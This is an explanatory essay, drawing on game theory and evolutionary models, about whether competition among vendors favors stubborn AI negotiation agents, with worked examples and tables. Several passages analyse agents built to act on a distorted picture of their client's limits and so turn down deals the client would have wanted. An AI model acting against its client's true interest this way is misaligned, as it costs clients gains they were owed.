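# Would competition among vendors favor stubborn negotiation agents?

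## Negotiation agents, stubbornness and selection by results

A negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains for a person or firm, called its client. Many now run on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, so they can trade offers and arguments in ordinary language and settle terms with little human help. A vendor supplies the agent, and the party on the other side, human or AI, is the counterpart. Clients can choose among vendors, and the obvious way is to compare the deals their agents get. Well before such agents existed, economists had asked whether this kind of comparison rewards stubbornness. In the early 2000s, some modeled populations of bargainers in which the types that earn more become more common, and in some of these models stubborn types survive.

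Suppose a firm that buys packaging from several hundred small suppliers tries two agents, each on 100 similar orders. On every order, a deal would leave the two sides $1,000 better off in total. The easygoing agent closes 95 deals and gets the firm $500 from each. The stubborn agent holds out for $650 and closes only 70. A purchasing manager who compares the average gain per deal will keep the stubborn agent, but one who compares total gains will keep the easygoing agent, which brought in $47,500 against the stubborn agent's $45,500. If the stubborn agent had closed 74 deals, it would have brought in $48,100 and been ahead on both measures.

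How many deals the stubborn agent loses depends partly on the suppliers. Those who can tell early that it will not move may give in, while others may press for their usual half and end up with nothing. If the suppliers buy the same agent, both sides will each hold out for $650 of a $1,000 gain and never close a deal. The firm's trial measures how an agent does against the counterparts it met in that trial.

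*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) found this trade-off in a competition between AI agents, where the friendlier ones closed more deals but took less from each. One agent, instructed to win by ruthless tactics, drove away so many counterparts that it struggled to gain much, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

### Who uses negotiation agents

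Large purchasing departments have used such agents for several years. In 2022 Walmart used a platform from the vendor Pactum to negotiate supplier contracts. Vaccaro and colleagues note that human negotiators could not feasibly have handled these contracts one by one. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, put the number of suppliers in the thousands. MIT Sloan reports that by June 2026 the shipping company Maersk and the telecom company Vodafone were also using agents for supplier deals at scale.

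These firms give their negotiation systems different amounts of authority. Revilla and Saenz (2025) report in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for low-margin, frequently purchased goods without human approval. At Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone used a semi-autonomous system for maintenance and operations contracts, in which software could adjust terms within limits while people made the critical decisions. Human approval protects better against bad deals than against lost ones, because a negotiation that collapses may never reach the approver.

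Consumers began using personal agents in large numbers only in the fall of 2026. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September, and within weeks the app ranked first in Apple's App Store, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up a Muse agent in its first month and a half, and that Meta says shopping is the most common use. One retiree in Houston had Muse call two subscription services. It canceled one subscription and negotiated a lower price for the other, saving a total of about $500 a year. But much of what NPR describes is price-watching, and surveys find that shoppers still prefer to handle the final purchase themselves.

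Sellers have agents too. Liang and Xu mention one that haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese secondhand marketplace. In *Project Deal* (2026), a trial by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees in an office market. They struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without human intervention.

### What the two sides divide

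Suppose the packaging firm can get the same boxes elsewhere for $9,000, counting the trouble of switching, and the supplier would rather turn down the order than fill it for less than $8,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The $1,000 difference is the surplus, the total gain from making a deal. The price determines how the two sides split it, and at $8,500 each gets half.

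A side's disagreement payoff is what it is left with if the talks fail, including its fallback options, delay and any other losses. For the firm here, that means having to buy the boxes elsewhere at $9,000. An impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal even though a deal would have benefited both sides. If the supplier's lowest acceptable price were $9,500, the two would also part without a deal, but this would not be an impasse because there would be no surplus to lose.

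Economists often model the division of a surplus as a Nash demand game. Two sides each name a share at the same time. If the shares add up to 100% or less, each side gets the share it named. Otherwise, each gets only its disagreement payoff.

The rules do not settle who gets what, because many pairs of demands are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own demand alone. Demands of 50 and 50 are one equilibrium. A side that asks for 51 instead pushes the total over 100 and gets nothing, and a side that asks for 49 gets one point less. Demands of 70 and 30 are also an equilibrium, since the side with 30 would lose all of it by asking for 31. The same is true of every other pair that adds up to exactly 100, such as 80 and 20. Demands of 60 and 60 are not an equilibrium, because either side could drop to 40 and collect 40 instead of nothing. Rasmusen (2020) points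 out in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that the game has a continuum of equilibria, including some in which the sides randomize, for instance between 30 and 70.

When both sides randomize between demanding 30 and demanding 70, some negotiations end in impasse. A demand of 30 is always compatible with the other side's, so it earns 30. A demand of 70 earns 70 when it meets 30 and nothing when it meets another 70. The two demands do equally well when the chance of meeting a 30 is 3/7, since 3/7 of 70 is 30. Each side then demands 70 with probability 4/7, so about a third of negotiations fail because both sides demand 70.

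Real counterparts seldom walk out at one exact number, so Rasmusen has the risk of breakdown rise gradually with toughness. In the simplest version, each side picks a number for its toughness. Its share of the surplus is its own number divided by the sum of the two, and the chance that talks break down is that sum divided by 12. In the only equilibrium, both sides pick 3. They split the surplus equally when they agree, but half of all negotiations fail, so each side can expect only a quarter of the surplus. If both picked 1, each could expect about 42%. But against a counterpart at 1, a side does better by going up to about 2.5, where it can expect 51%, so neither would stay at 1. How much is lost depends on how sharply the risk of breakdown rises. In a variant where it rises more steeply near the equilibrium, only about 17% of negotiations fail.

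### Selection by results

The bargainers in these games calculate their demands. One can instead give each bargainer a fixed way of behaving and study which behaviors spread in the same games. Selection by results is any process in which types that earn more become more common. The process need not be biological. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that "evolution" can here mean a change in beliefs and norms over time. *Evolutionary Games and the Replicator Dynamics*, by Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma, includes oligopoly (competition among a few firms) among the subjects to which the mathematics applies.

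The standard rule for how the mix of types changes is the replicator dynamic:

new share = old share × (the type's fitness ÷ the average fitness)

In a market for negotiation agents, a type is a way of bargaining, such as always demanding 70% of the surplus. Its population share is the fraction of all negotiations that agents of that type handle. Its fitness, which in biology means reproductive success, is the score that clients see when they compare agents. New releases introduce new variants, as mutations do. A type's share grows when clients switch to it for its better scores, or when vendors copy a competitor that is doing well with it.

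Suppose that 20% of agents demand 70, the other 80% demand 30, and they meet at random. An agent that demands 70 succeeds in 80% of its negotiations and averages 56, while an agent that demands 30 always gets 30. The average over all agents is 35.2, so the new share of agents that demand 70 is 20% × 56 ÷ 35.2, or about 32%. After another round it is 43%. As these agents spread, they meet each other more often and their average score falls. At a share of 4/7, about 57%, both types earn 30 and the shares stop changing. Selection thus reaches the same share as the randomizing equilibrium without any agent or client having to calculate it.

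The model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives each individual a base level of fitness before any encounter. In a market, this could stand for everything clients value in an agent apart from its bargaining, such as a low fee or a good fit with the firm's other software. If both types start with a base of 100 points, the greedy type's share rises from 20% to only 23% in the same first round. The market still moves in the same direction, but much more slowly when bargaining results are a small part of what clients pay for.

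The evolutionary model fits a market imperfectly. The replicator dynamic assumes a very large population in which the chance of meeting a type equals its share, whereas a few vendors may supply most agents. The score that clients see can differ from what the agent gained for them. Vendors also design their releases instead of varying them blindly, as mutation does. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reported in October that Anthropic was consulting law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before having its own agents negotiate. A vendor that asks this question is choosing how stubborn its agents will be, and selection by results can act only on the agents that vendors release.

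Two notions of stability describe where such a process can settle. A type is evolutionarily stable if, once almost all agents are of that type, a rare agent of any other type earns less than they do. It is neutrally stable if a rare agent of another type cannot earn more but may earn as much, in which case the other type can persist or become more common by chance.

In the Nash demand game, demanding 50 is evolutionarily stable. Among agents that all demand 50, a newcomer that asks for more gets nothing and one that asks for less gets less. But the mix of agents that demand 70 and agents that demand 30 also keeps newcomers out. An agent that demands 50 there succeeds only against those that demand 30, so it averages about 21 and loses ground to the existing types, which average 30. The same market could therefore settle in either state, depending on where it started. Clients get 50 each and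 every negotiation succeeds in the first state, while in the second they average 30 and a third of negotiations end in impasse. Selection does not tend to move the market out of the worse state.

Whether selection favors tough bargaining depends on the rules of the negotiation as well as the starting point. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) presents a two-stage version of the Nash demand game in which tough behavior survives and can waste almost all the surplus. It also examines the ultimatum game, in which one side makes a single offer and the other can only accept or reject it. Selection eliminates tough behavior in that game, provided the side making the offer cannot directly observe the other's commitment to rejecting low offers.

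### Toughness, skill and a good alternative

People use "hard bargaining" to mean at least three things, and a client who sees only a good price cannot tell them apart. From here on, toughness means the gap between the worst terms an agent acts as if it would accept and the worst terms that would leave its client no worse off. The packaging firm's true limit is $9,000, so an agent that refuses to pay more than $8,600 has a toughness of $400. If the supplier will not go below $8,700, there is no deal, and the firm misses a gain of up to $300.

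If a rival supplier offers the same boxes for $8,600, the firm's true limit drops to that price, and an agent that refuses to pay more has no toughness. The agent behaves exactly as before, but walking away from $8,700 now saves the firm money because the firm has a good alternative, which any competent agent would have used.

Skill is the ability to get better terms from the same limits without losing more deals. A skilled agent works out how low the supplier can go, hides its own limit, and finds trades across several issues, such as a longer contract for a lower price. Tests suggest that skill varies a lot between agents. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes work in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. In Anthropic's office market, stronger models got better terms, while instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Toughness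 can also be negative, meaning that an agent accepts a deal that loses money. Liang and Xu found that the weakest models they tested accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, which looks more like a lack of skill than generosity.

The effect of competition among vendors depends on why an agent scores well. If the scores come from skill, clients who choose that agent push vendors to build better negotiators, and the number of impasses need not rise. If the scores come from the alternatives its clients happened to have, they are weak evidence about the agent, and a client with worse alternatives will be disappointed. Only when the scores come from toughness does the market select for agents that turn down deals their clients would have wanted.

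Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, treat toughness as a bias, a state of mind that people enter when they have to make a stand against somebody else. A biased bargainer who threatens to refuse is not bluffing. This can move a supplier as much as a rival quote would. A supplier that hears an agent turn down $8,700 cannot tell from the refusal alone whether someone else has offered $8,600 or the agent is just stubborn. If the supplier is convinced that the refusal is final, its best reply in both cases is to come down to $8,600.

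## How visible toughness can raise a bargainer's payoff

A supplier has good reason to doubt a buyer who says an offer is final, because a buyer who could afford more would say the same. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the buyer can make the claim believable by making it true. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling concluded that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength", since the buyer gains by giving up the freedom to pay more.

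If the seller does not know about the bet, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The bet can also fail when the seller does know. The third party will collect nothing from a sale at $16,000, so the seller can offer the third party a small payment to cancel the bet. The seller may already have made a similar bet never to go below $19,000, in which case there is no sale. Schelling also recognized that an angry seller might keep the house out of spite.

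Hiring an agent is another way to commit. A client can give an agent instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see them. If a board has authorized its purchasing agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the agent is in the same position as the buyer with the bet. An agent can also have stronger reasons than its client to stand firm. Schelling's example is a car insurer, whose threat to go to court is more credible than a private driver's because the insurer has a reputation to protect in later cases. A vendor whose agents handle thousands of negotiations might have the same reason to stand firm.

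In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea of binding oneself in graduate school and then kept seeing examples of it during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. More recently, Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* built a formal model in which bargainers can commit because they would lose something by backing down.

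### Acting on one goal and earning by another

Schelling's buyer plans the commitment, but selection by results can produce the same effect without a plan if some bargainers pursue a goal that differs from their real interest. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2006) studies this possibility using the indirect evolutionary approach, in which each individual pursues its own goal as well as it can, but its actual payoff determines how fast its type spreads. A type here is a fixed goal, and the individual adjusts its demand to each opponent, whereas in simpler models of selection a type is a fixed demand, such as 70% of the surplus.

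In symbols, two sides i and j choose actions xᵢ and xⱼ, such as how much to ask for. Side i's true payoff is Π(xᵢ, xⱼ), but it acts to maximize

U = Π(xᵢ, xⱼ) + B(xᵢ, xⱼ, τ)

where B is the bias and the number τ gives its size and direction. When τ is zero the bias disappears and the side pursues its true payoff. Given their types, the two sides reach the Nash equilibrium of the game as they perceive it. Each then collects Π, and selection acts on Π alone.

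In a market for negotiation agents, a vendor would build in τ, on purpose or not. For example, an agent might treat any price above $8,600 as a loss to its client, although the client's true limit is $9,000. The agent would bargain sensibly given the lower limit, and the client would judge it by the money actually saved.

### Why a small bias can pay

For example, suppose a good costs its seller 0 and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer acts on its true value, but the seller acts as if its cost were t, where t measures the seller's toughness. The price is halfway between t and the buyer's value.

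The seller makes a deal only with buyers whose value is at least t, which happens with probability (100 − t)/100. Those buyers' values average (100 + t)/2. The average price on closed deals is midway between that and t, or (100 + 3t)/4. Multiplying the probability of a deal by the average price gives

seller's average earnings = (10000 + 200t − 3t²) / 400

| Seller's toughness (t) | Deals closed | Average price per closed deal | Seller earns on average | Buyer earns on average |
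|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 90% | 32.5 | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| 33.3 | 67% | 50 | 33.3 | 11.1 |
| 66.7 | 33% | 75 | 25 | 2.8 |
| 90 | 10% | 92.5 | 9.3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The seller earns the most at a toughness of 33.3, even though a third of its negotiations then end without a deal. Its earnings rise by a third, while the buyer's fall by more than half.

Toughness (t) loses the seller some deals but raises the price on the rest. At t = 10, the seller loses its deals with buyers whose value is below 10. Those buyers would have paid at most 5, and the loss averages 0.25 per negotiation. The price is 5 higher in the other 90% of negotiations, which adds an average of 4.5. At t = 1, the loss is 0.0025 and the gain is 0.495, about 200 times as much. As t approaches zero, the loss shrinks in proportion to the square of t, while the gain shrinks only in proportion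 to t.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel call these the direct and indirect effects of a bias. The direct effect comes from the individual's own distorted choice, and the indirect effect from the way the other side changes its behavior in response. A slight increase in side i's bias changes its true payoff by

(∂Π/∂xᵢ × change in xᵢ) + (∂Π/∂xⱼ × change in xⱼ)

An unbiased side i has already chosen the action that maximizes its payoff, so ∂Π/∂xᵢ is zero and a slight deviation barely lowers that payoff. The counterpart j chose its action to maximize its own payoff, so ∂Π/∂xⱼ is generally not zero. Even a small change in the counterpart's action therefore usually raises or lowers side i's payoff noticeably.

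Whether it gains or loses depends on the game. Under conditions that ensure a single outcome, the bias that survives selection has the same sign as the product

∂Π/∂xⱼ × ∂²Π/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ × ∂²B/∂xᵢ∂τ

with every term measured where both sides are unbiased. The first term is positive if a side benefits when its counterpart does more of whatever the action is. The second is positive if more by one side makes it worthwhile for the other to do more as well, and negative if it makes the other cut back. The third is positive if a larger τ makes the biased side do more. In words, selection favors a bias in whichever direction leads the counterpart to behave more helpfully.

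The theory can predict tough agents or soft ones, depending on how counterparts respond. Suppose the action is how much to demand. A larger demand by the counterpart hurts the bargainer, so the first term is negative. If the counterpart responds to a larger demand by demanding less, the second term is negative too, and selection favors bargainers that want more than their true interest warrants. If the counterpart responds by demanding more, the product changes sign, and selection favors bargainers that are softer than their true interest warrants.

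It can also predict neither, as in the simplest of Rasmusen's games with a gradual risk of breakdown, where both sides pick a toughness of 3 in equilibrium. A side's best reply to a counterpart at x is √(12x) − x, which is 3 at x = 3 and still 2.93 at x = 4. A counterpart that becomes slightly tougher therefore gets practically no concession, and the product above is zero. According to a companion paper, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), such cases are exceptions, because in almost every game some amount of almost every kind of distortion benefits the player, and selection does not eliminate it.

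### When both sides become tougher

In the price example, buyers can become tougher too. Suppose the buyer acts as if its value were s less than it is. The seller's best toughness is then (100 − s)/3, and by the same calculation the buyer's is (100 − t)/3. Both conditions hold only when t and s are 25. The two sides then make a deal only if the buyer's value is at least 50, so half of all negotiations end in impasse. Each side earns 18.75 on average, instead of the 25 it would earn if neither were tough.

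Neither side can escape this outcome alone. A seller with no toughness, facing buyers with a toughness of 25, closes 75% of its deals but earns only 14.1. A client who compared this seller's results with a typical tough agent's would switch to the tough agent, even though clients as a group would be better off if all agents were straightforward.

Selection would move toughness to 25 from a wide range of starting points. Suppose vendors on both sides of the market offer agents with every toughness from 0 to 50. However tough the buyers' agents are within that range, a seller's agent with a toughness below 16.7 earns less than one at 16.7, and one above 33.3 earns less than one at 33.3. Agents outside these bounds become rarer until almost none remain, and the same happens among buyers' agents. Against the agents that are left, only a toughness between 22.2 and 27.8 can be best. The next round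 narrows the range to 24.1 to 25.9, and further rounds shrink it toward 25.

Game theorists call a game dominance solvable if this kind of repeated elimination leaves only one possibility. The main theorem of Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel is that the population converges to a single type if the choice of types is dominance solvable and any two types that meet have exactly one equilibrium between them. The theorem holds for any starting mix that includes every type and for a broad class of processes, including the replicator dynamic, in which types with higher average payoffs grow faster.

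When a game has only one equilibrium, each meeting has a definite payoff. With several, whether a bias raises a bargainer's payoff could depend on which equilibrium the two sides happened to play. Dominance solvability makes the final result independent of where the population started. Both properties hold if each side's best choice always moves by less than the other side's choice does. In the price example, it moves by a third as much. The theorem does not cover the Nash demand game, which has many equilibria.

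Much of the earlier research showed only that a biased population could resist a few unbiased newcomers. It did not establish whether a population would become biased in the first place, which matters more for a market that is only now forming.

### Moderate toughness in bargaining with private limits

Heifetz and Segev applied this method to bargaining in which neither side knows the other's true limit. *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004) restates the model for a seller's cost and a buyer's value that are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The negotiation can follow many procedures, and the outcome depends on P, the probability of a deal when neither side is tough, and on U and V, the average gains of the seller and the buyer, counting failed negotiations as zero.

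The seller's toughness t raises every cost it acts on, and the buyer's toughness s lowers every value. The range over which deals remain possible shrinks from 1 to L = 1 − t − s. The model assumes that the procedure works in the same way on this smaller range. The probability of a deal then falls to P × L², and the seller's gain as the seller perceives it falls to U × L³. But the seller truly gains t more from each deal than it perceives, so

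seller's true average gain = U × L³ + P × L² × t

When neither side is tough, a little toughness changes this gain at the rate P − 3U. The P term comes from the extra gain on each deal, and the 3U term comes from the shrinking range. A little toughness therefore raises the seller's gain if U/P, the seller's average gain per closed deal, is less than a third of the full range. The same holds for the buyer with V/P.

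These two inequalities define the class of bargaining procedures in which toughness survives. They hold when moderately profitable deals have a fair chance of going through, but not when only exceptionally profitable deals do. Together they imply that the two sides' average joint gain per deal is less than two-thirds of the range. Nearly all the bargaining equilibria that Heifetz and Segev found in the literature meet this limit on the joint gain.

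Within this class, the population ends at a seller's toughness of

t = (P − 3U) / (P + 3(P − U − V))

and the buyer's toughness has V in place of U in the numerator. Toughness stays moderate because the probability of a deal falls with the square of the remaining range. Each further step adds the same amount to the true gain from a closed deal, but there are fewer and fewer deals on which to collect it.

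One procedure in this class is a sealed-bid auction in which each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. When values and costs are on a scale from 0 to 100, even bargainers with no toughness name prices that differ from their true limits, and they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. Selection adds a toughness of 10 on each side, which raises the required gap to 40. The share of negotiations that end in a deal falls from 28% to 18%, although half of all pairs could gain from a deal. The joint gain per negotiation falls from 14.1 to 10.8.

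Subsidizing completed deals can make up for the lost ones in this model, but the subsidy has to be larger than it would be without toughness, because a larger surplus also makes toughness more rewarding. If toughness did not exist, a subsidy of 16.7 to each side per completed deal would be enough to bring about every deal that benefits the two sides. When toughness adapts to the subsidy, the same result takes a subsidy twice as large, and toughness rises from 10 to 16.7. The joint gain after subtracting the subsidy is the same in both cases.

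The model requires less visibility than Schelling's house sale. Each side knows how far the other shifts its limit, but not the true limit. In a market for agents, counterparts might learn that a vendor's agents usually act as if a client's limit were 10% tighter than it is, without knowing any particular client's limit.

*A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (Little and Zeitzoff, 2017) found a related trade-off in war, where irrational toughness brings better bargains but also more conflict that leaves both sides worse off.

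### Overconfidence works in the same way

A mistaken belief can make a negotiation agent behave as if it were stubborn. If the packaging firm's agent wrongly believes that a rival supplier will sell for $8,600, it will turn down $8,700 just as firmly as an agent with a toughness of $400. It will do the same if it overestimates the chance that the supplier will give in. Heifetz and Spiegel (2001), in *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions*, cite experiments in which parties to legal disputes were reluctant to settle because they were too optimistic about their case.

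Their model concerns people who overestimate the return to their own actions. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each unit actually earns 100 minus their combined output. If both firms know this, each produces 33.3 units and earns 1,111. If one firm believes the 100 is 120, it produces 46.7 units, and its realistic rival, expecting that higher output, cuts back to 26.7. The optimist then earns 1,244 and the realist earns 711.

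Optimists spread, and the population ends up overestimating the market by 20%. Each firm then earns only 800. But a firm that believed the figure was 200 would earn nothing, even after driving its realistic rival out of production, because its own output would push the return per unit to zero. Heifetz and Spiegel therefore describe the optimism that survives as cautious.

The method also applies to how much individuals care about each other. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel find that selection leads to moderate spite when one side's activity hurts the other, and to moderate altruism when it helps. At one moderate level of rivalry in their model, individuals end up acting as if each dollar the other side earns costs them 13 cents. When the activities are helpful to the same degree, they act as if that dollar were worth 18 cents to them. A negotiation over a long joint project may resemble the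 second case more than a single argument over price does, so selection there could favor visible concern for the other side.

Unlike stubbornness, optimism lasts only if experience doesn't correct it. A firm that kept checking its results would learn that the figure is 100. Heifetz and Spiegel suggest that optimists never correct the error because they dismiss some of their bad results as flukes. A vendor could correct it by training an agent to predict accurately what counterparts will accept. If the vendor instead trains the agent to earn as much as possible, the tough behavior may remain, because it earns more against counterparts that give way.

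### Extreme toughness and counterparts that do not react

The tougher the other side is, the less toughness a bargainer can profitably adopt. In the price example, a seller facing buyers with no toughness can raise its own toughness to 66.7 before it earns less than a straightforward seller would. Against buyers with a toughness of 25, the limit is 50. These limits matter only to clients who count failed negotiations, because the average price on closed deals keeps rising with toughness.

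Any toughness lowers a seller's earnings if the price does not respond to it, so selection would remove toughness. Suppose that buyers always offer half their value, however tough the seller is. A seller with toughness t then turns away every buyer whose value is below 2t and earns 25 − t²/100. Its earnings fall from 25 at zero toughness to 24 at a toughness of 10 and 18.75 at 25.

Few markets consist entirely of such buyers. If half of the buyers respond as in the original example and half do not, the seller's best toughness is about 14, which earns it 26.8. Heifetz and Spiegel get a similar result by letting individuals sometimes face situations in which nobody reacts to them. The surviving optimism shrinks as these situations become more common, and it vanishes only when every situation is of this kind. The same happens as counterparts become less able to recognize a bias.

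Heifetz and Spiegel contrast their result with competitive markets, where each trader is anonymous and too small to influence the others, and traders with inaccurate beliefs lose out. A personal agent that watches posted prices is in much the same situation. The shop does not know how stubborn the agent is and will not change its price for one customer, so the agent gains nothing by refusing a price its client would gladly pay.

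A counterpart can also respond by becoming tougher. If the buyer in the price example matches the seller's toughness, the price stays at half the buyer's value and the seller again earns 25 − t²/100. If the buyer adds two units for each of the seller's, the price falls, and a seller with a toughness of 10 earns 19.3 instead of 25. Slight toughness raises the seller's earnings only if the buyer adds less than one unit for each of the seller's.

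## Inflexible and accommodating agents in the same population

Tough agents do well in the models above because their counterparts give way. But clients might stop using agents that give way if agents that never did earned more. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, put both types into one population and studied which would survive.

An inflexible agent makes the same demand of every counterpart, and the population can contain a type for every possible demand. An accommodating agent recognizes what an inflexible counterpart will demand and takes the rest of the surplus. Two accommodating agents split the surplus equally. The other rules are those of the Nash demand game, so both agents earn nothing if their demands are incompatible.

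Ellingsen found that when the size of the surplus is known, selection favors inflexible agents that insist on at least half, and the only lasting outcome is an equal split. When the size is uncertain enough, accommodating agents survive alongside greedy inflexible ones, and some negotiations end in impasse.

### Fair, greedy and accommodating agents

Three types of agent are enough to show how this works. In this example, the surplus is 1, fair agents always demand 0.5, and greedy agents always demand 0.8. Each row of the table shows what one type earns against each type of counterpart.

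| | Against fair | Against greedy | Against accommodating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair agent earns | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Greedy agent earns | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Accommodating agent earns | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The accommodating agent never does worse than the fair one. They differ only against a greedy agent, when the accommodating agent settles for 0.2 and the fair agent gets nothing. A client who cared about each negotiation separately would always pick the accommodating agent.

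Greedy agents earn money only from accommodating ones. In a market without greedy agents, every negotiation ends in an equal split of 0.5 each. A greedy newcomer earns 0.8 when it meets an accommodating agent and nothing otherwise, so it averages more than 0.5 only if more than 62.5% of agents are accommodating. If only 40% are, it averages 0.32 and disappears. Fair agents keep greed unprofitable by refusing greedy demands, but each refusal costs the fair agent's own client 0.2, while everyone else in the market benefits.

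How many fair agents a market needs depends on how much a newcomer might demand. A newcomer that demands 0.6 of the surplus can invade only if more than 83% of agents are accommodating. One that demands the whole surplus can invade if more than 50% are, provided that accommodating agents will settle for nothing. This condition hardly matters, because the threshold for a demand of 0.99 is 50.5%. A market can therefore resist every demand above half only if most of its agents are fair. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) describes this as the stable set in Ellingsen's model, where more than half of the population demands exactly half of the surplus and everyone else is accommodating.

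These states are only neutrally stable. Fair and accommodating agents earn the same while no other types are around, so their shares can drift. Newcomers also push the shares toward accommodating agents. If greedy agents briefly reach 5% of the market, accommodating agents earn 0.01 more per negotiation than fair ones until the greedy agents are gone. Newcomers that ask for too little have a similar effect, since an accommodating agent takes 0.8 from a counterpart that asks for 0.2. Greedy agents that fail to take hold can therefore still leave the market slightly more open to later greedy agents.

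The outcome also depends on the starting mix. Under the replicator dynamic, a market that starts with 60% fair, 20% greedy and 20% accommodating agents loses its greedy agents and settles at about 72% fair and 28% accommodating. In a market that starts with a third of each, the greedy agents first shrink to about 18%, but by then 55% of agents are accommodating, and greedy agents begin to earn more than the average again. They recover, and the fair agents die out. In *Evolutionary Models of Bargaining*, Carpenter (2002) compared this kind of calculation with computer simulations. Dawid and Dermietzel likewise report that, in a population of 1,000, the equal split emerged only if enough agents were fair to begin with.

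### How greedy and accommodating agents coexist

Once the fair agents are gone, greedy and accommodating agents limit each other's market share. If accommodating agents make up a share a of the market, greedy agents earn 0.8 from them and nothing from each other, or 0.8a on average. Accommodating agents earn 0.5 from each other and 0.2 from greedy agents, or 0.5a + 0.2(1 − a) on average. Both types earn the same amount, 0.32, when the market is 40% accommodating and 60% greedy. Two greedy agents then meet in 36% of negotiations, all of which end in impasse.

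Fair agents cannot return on their own. A fair newcomer would reach a deal only with the 40% of agents that are accommodating and would earn 0.2.

However, a greedier agent that demands 0.9 can enter. It reaches deals with the same 40% of counterparts and earns 0.36. Both greedy types reach deals only with accommodating agents, so the one that demands more always earns more and replaces the other. The same calculation for other demands gives the following results.

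| Greedy agents demand | Share of greedy agents | Share of accommodating agents | Each earns on average | Negotiations that end in impasse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 80% | 0.48 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 60% | 0.42 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 40% | 0.32 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 20% | 0.18 | 64% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

At each step down the table, a newcomer profits, but everyone, including the newcomer's own type, is poorer afterward. In the model, this continues to the last row, so no mix of greedy and accommodating agents is stable when the size of the surplus is known.

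### When the size of the surplus is uncertain

An agent usually has to decide how firm to be before it knows how much there is to divide. This helps accommodating agents, which can adjust to a small surplus. It also limits greed, because a very high demand may exceed the whole surplus.

Suppose the surplus is equally likely to be anything from $500 to $1,500. Inflexible agents insist on a fixed dollar amount, while accommodating agents learn the actual surplus during the talks. Two inflexible agents that each insist on $500, half of the average surplus, can agree only when the surplus is at least $1,000, so half of their negotiations fail and each earns $250 on average. An accommodating newcomer to a population of these agents takes whatever is left above $500, which is also $500 on average, so it earns twice as much as they do.

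If all agents are accommodating, each earns $500. A greedy agent among them that insists on $750 gets it in three out of four negotiations and averages $562. One that insists on $1,200 succeeds only 30% of the time and averages $360, so demanding as much as possible is not the best strategy here.

This market settles at about 81% accommodating agents and 19% greedy ones that insist on about $684. Both types earn $468 on average, and no other fixed demand would earn more. About 9% of negotiations end in impasse, either because two greedy agents meet or because the surplus is smaller than a greedy agent's demand. Ellingsen's 1995 version of *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* explains that "flexibility attracts greediness".

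The example depends on demands being fixed in dollars. Agents that insisted on half of the actual surplus would always agree with each other, as they do when the surplus is known. But an agent would need to know both sides' limits to do this, and its counterpart has a strong incentive to hide its own.

Uncertainty about the size of the surplus can favor fair agents over greedy ones. Khan (2018), in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, notes that when the surplus varies somewhat in size, the only stable population in Ellingsen's model consists entirely of fair agents. Kim and Lee (2023), in *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game*, also get a fair outcome from an uncertain surplus. In their game, two players bid for shares in turn and receive their bids only if the surplus proves large enough. Players who care only about their own payoff bid too high and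 often get nothing. Players who dislike unequal shares bid less, fail less often and earn more. But this result fails if players are even slightly unsure what type they face.

### Simulations of the cycle

Ellingsen's analysis of the case where the surplus is known suggests that markets will settle on an equal split. Dawid and Dermietzel tested this with a simulation in which new types keep appearing. They had 100 agents bargain in random pairs for 50,000 periods. Each agent either made one of 11 fixed demands (from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1) or was accommodating. From time to time the agents copied others that had earned more, but in 1% of these updates an agent picked a type at random. If two demands left part of the surplus unclaimed, the agents shared that part in proportion to their demands, so every deal was worth an average of 0.5 per side.

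Nearly every agent soon demanded half and kept doing so when the population had no accommodating agents. When it included them, the equal split lasted for long stretches and then collapsed.

In one typical run, almost all agents were fair until shortly before period 20,000. Then a few became accommodating, and some agents briefly demanded only 0.2, so the accommodating agents gained by taking more. The rest of the shift from fair to accommodating agents was due to chance, because the two types earn almost the same. Nearly every negotiation still ended in an equal split throughout the shift.

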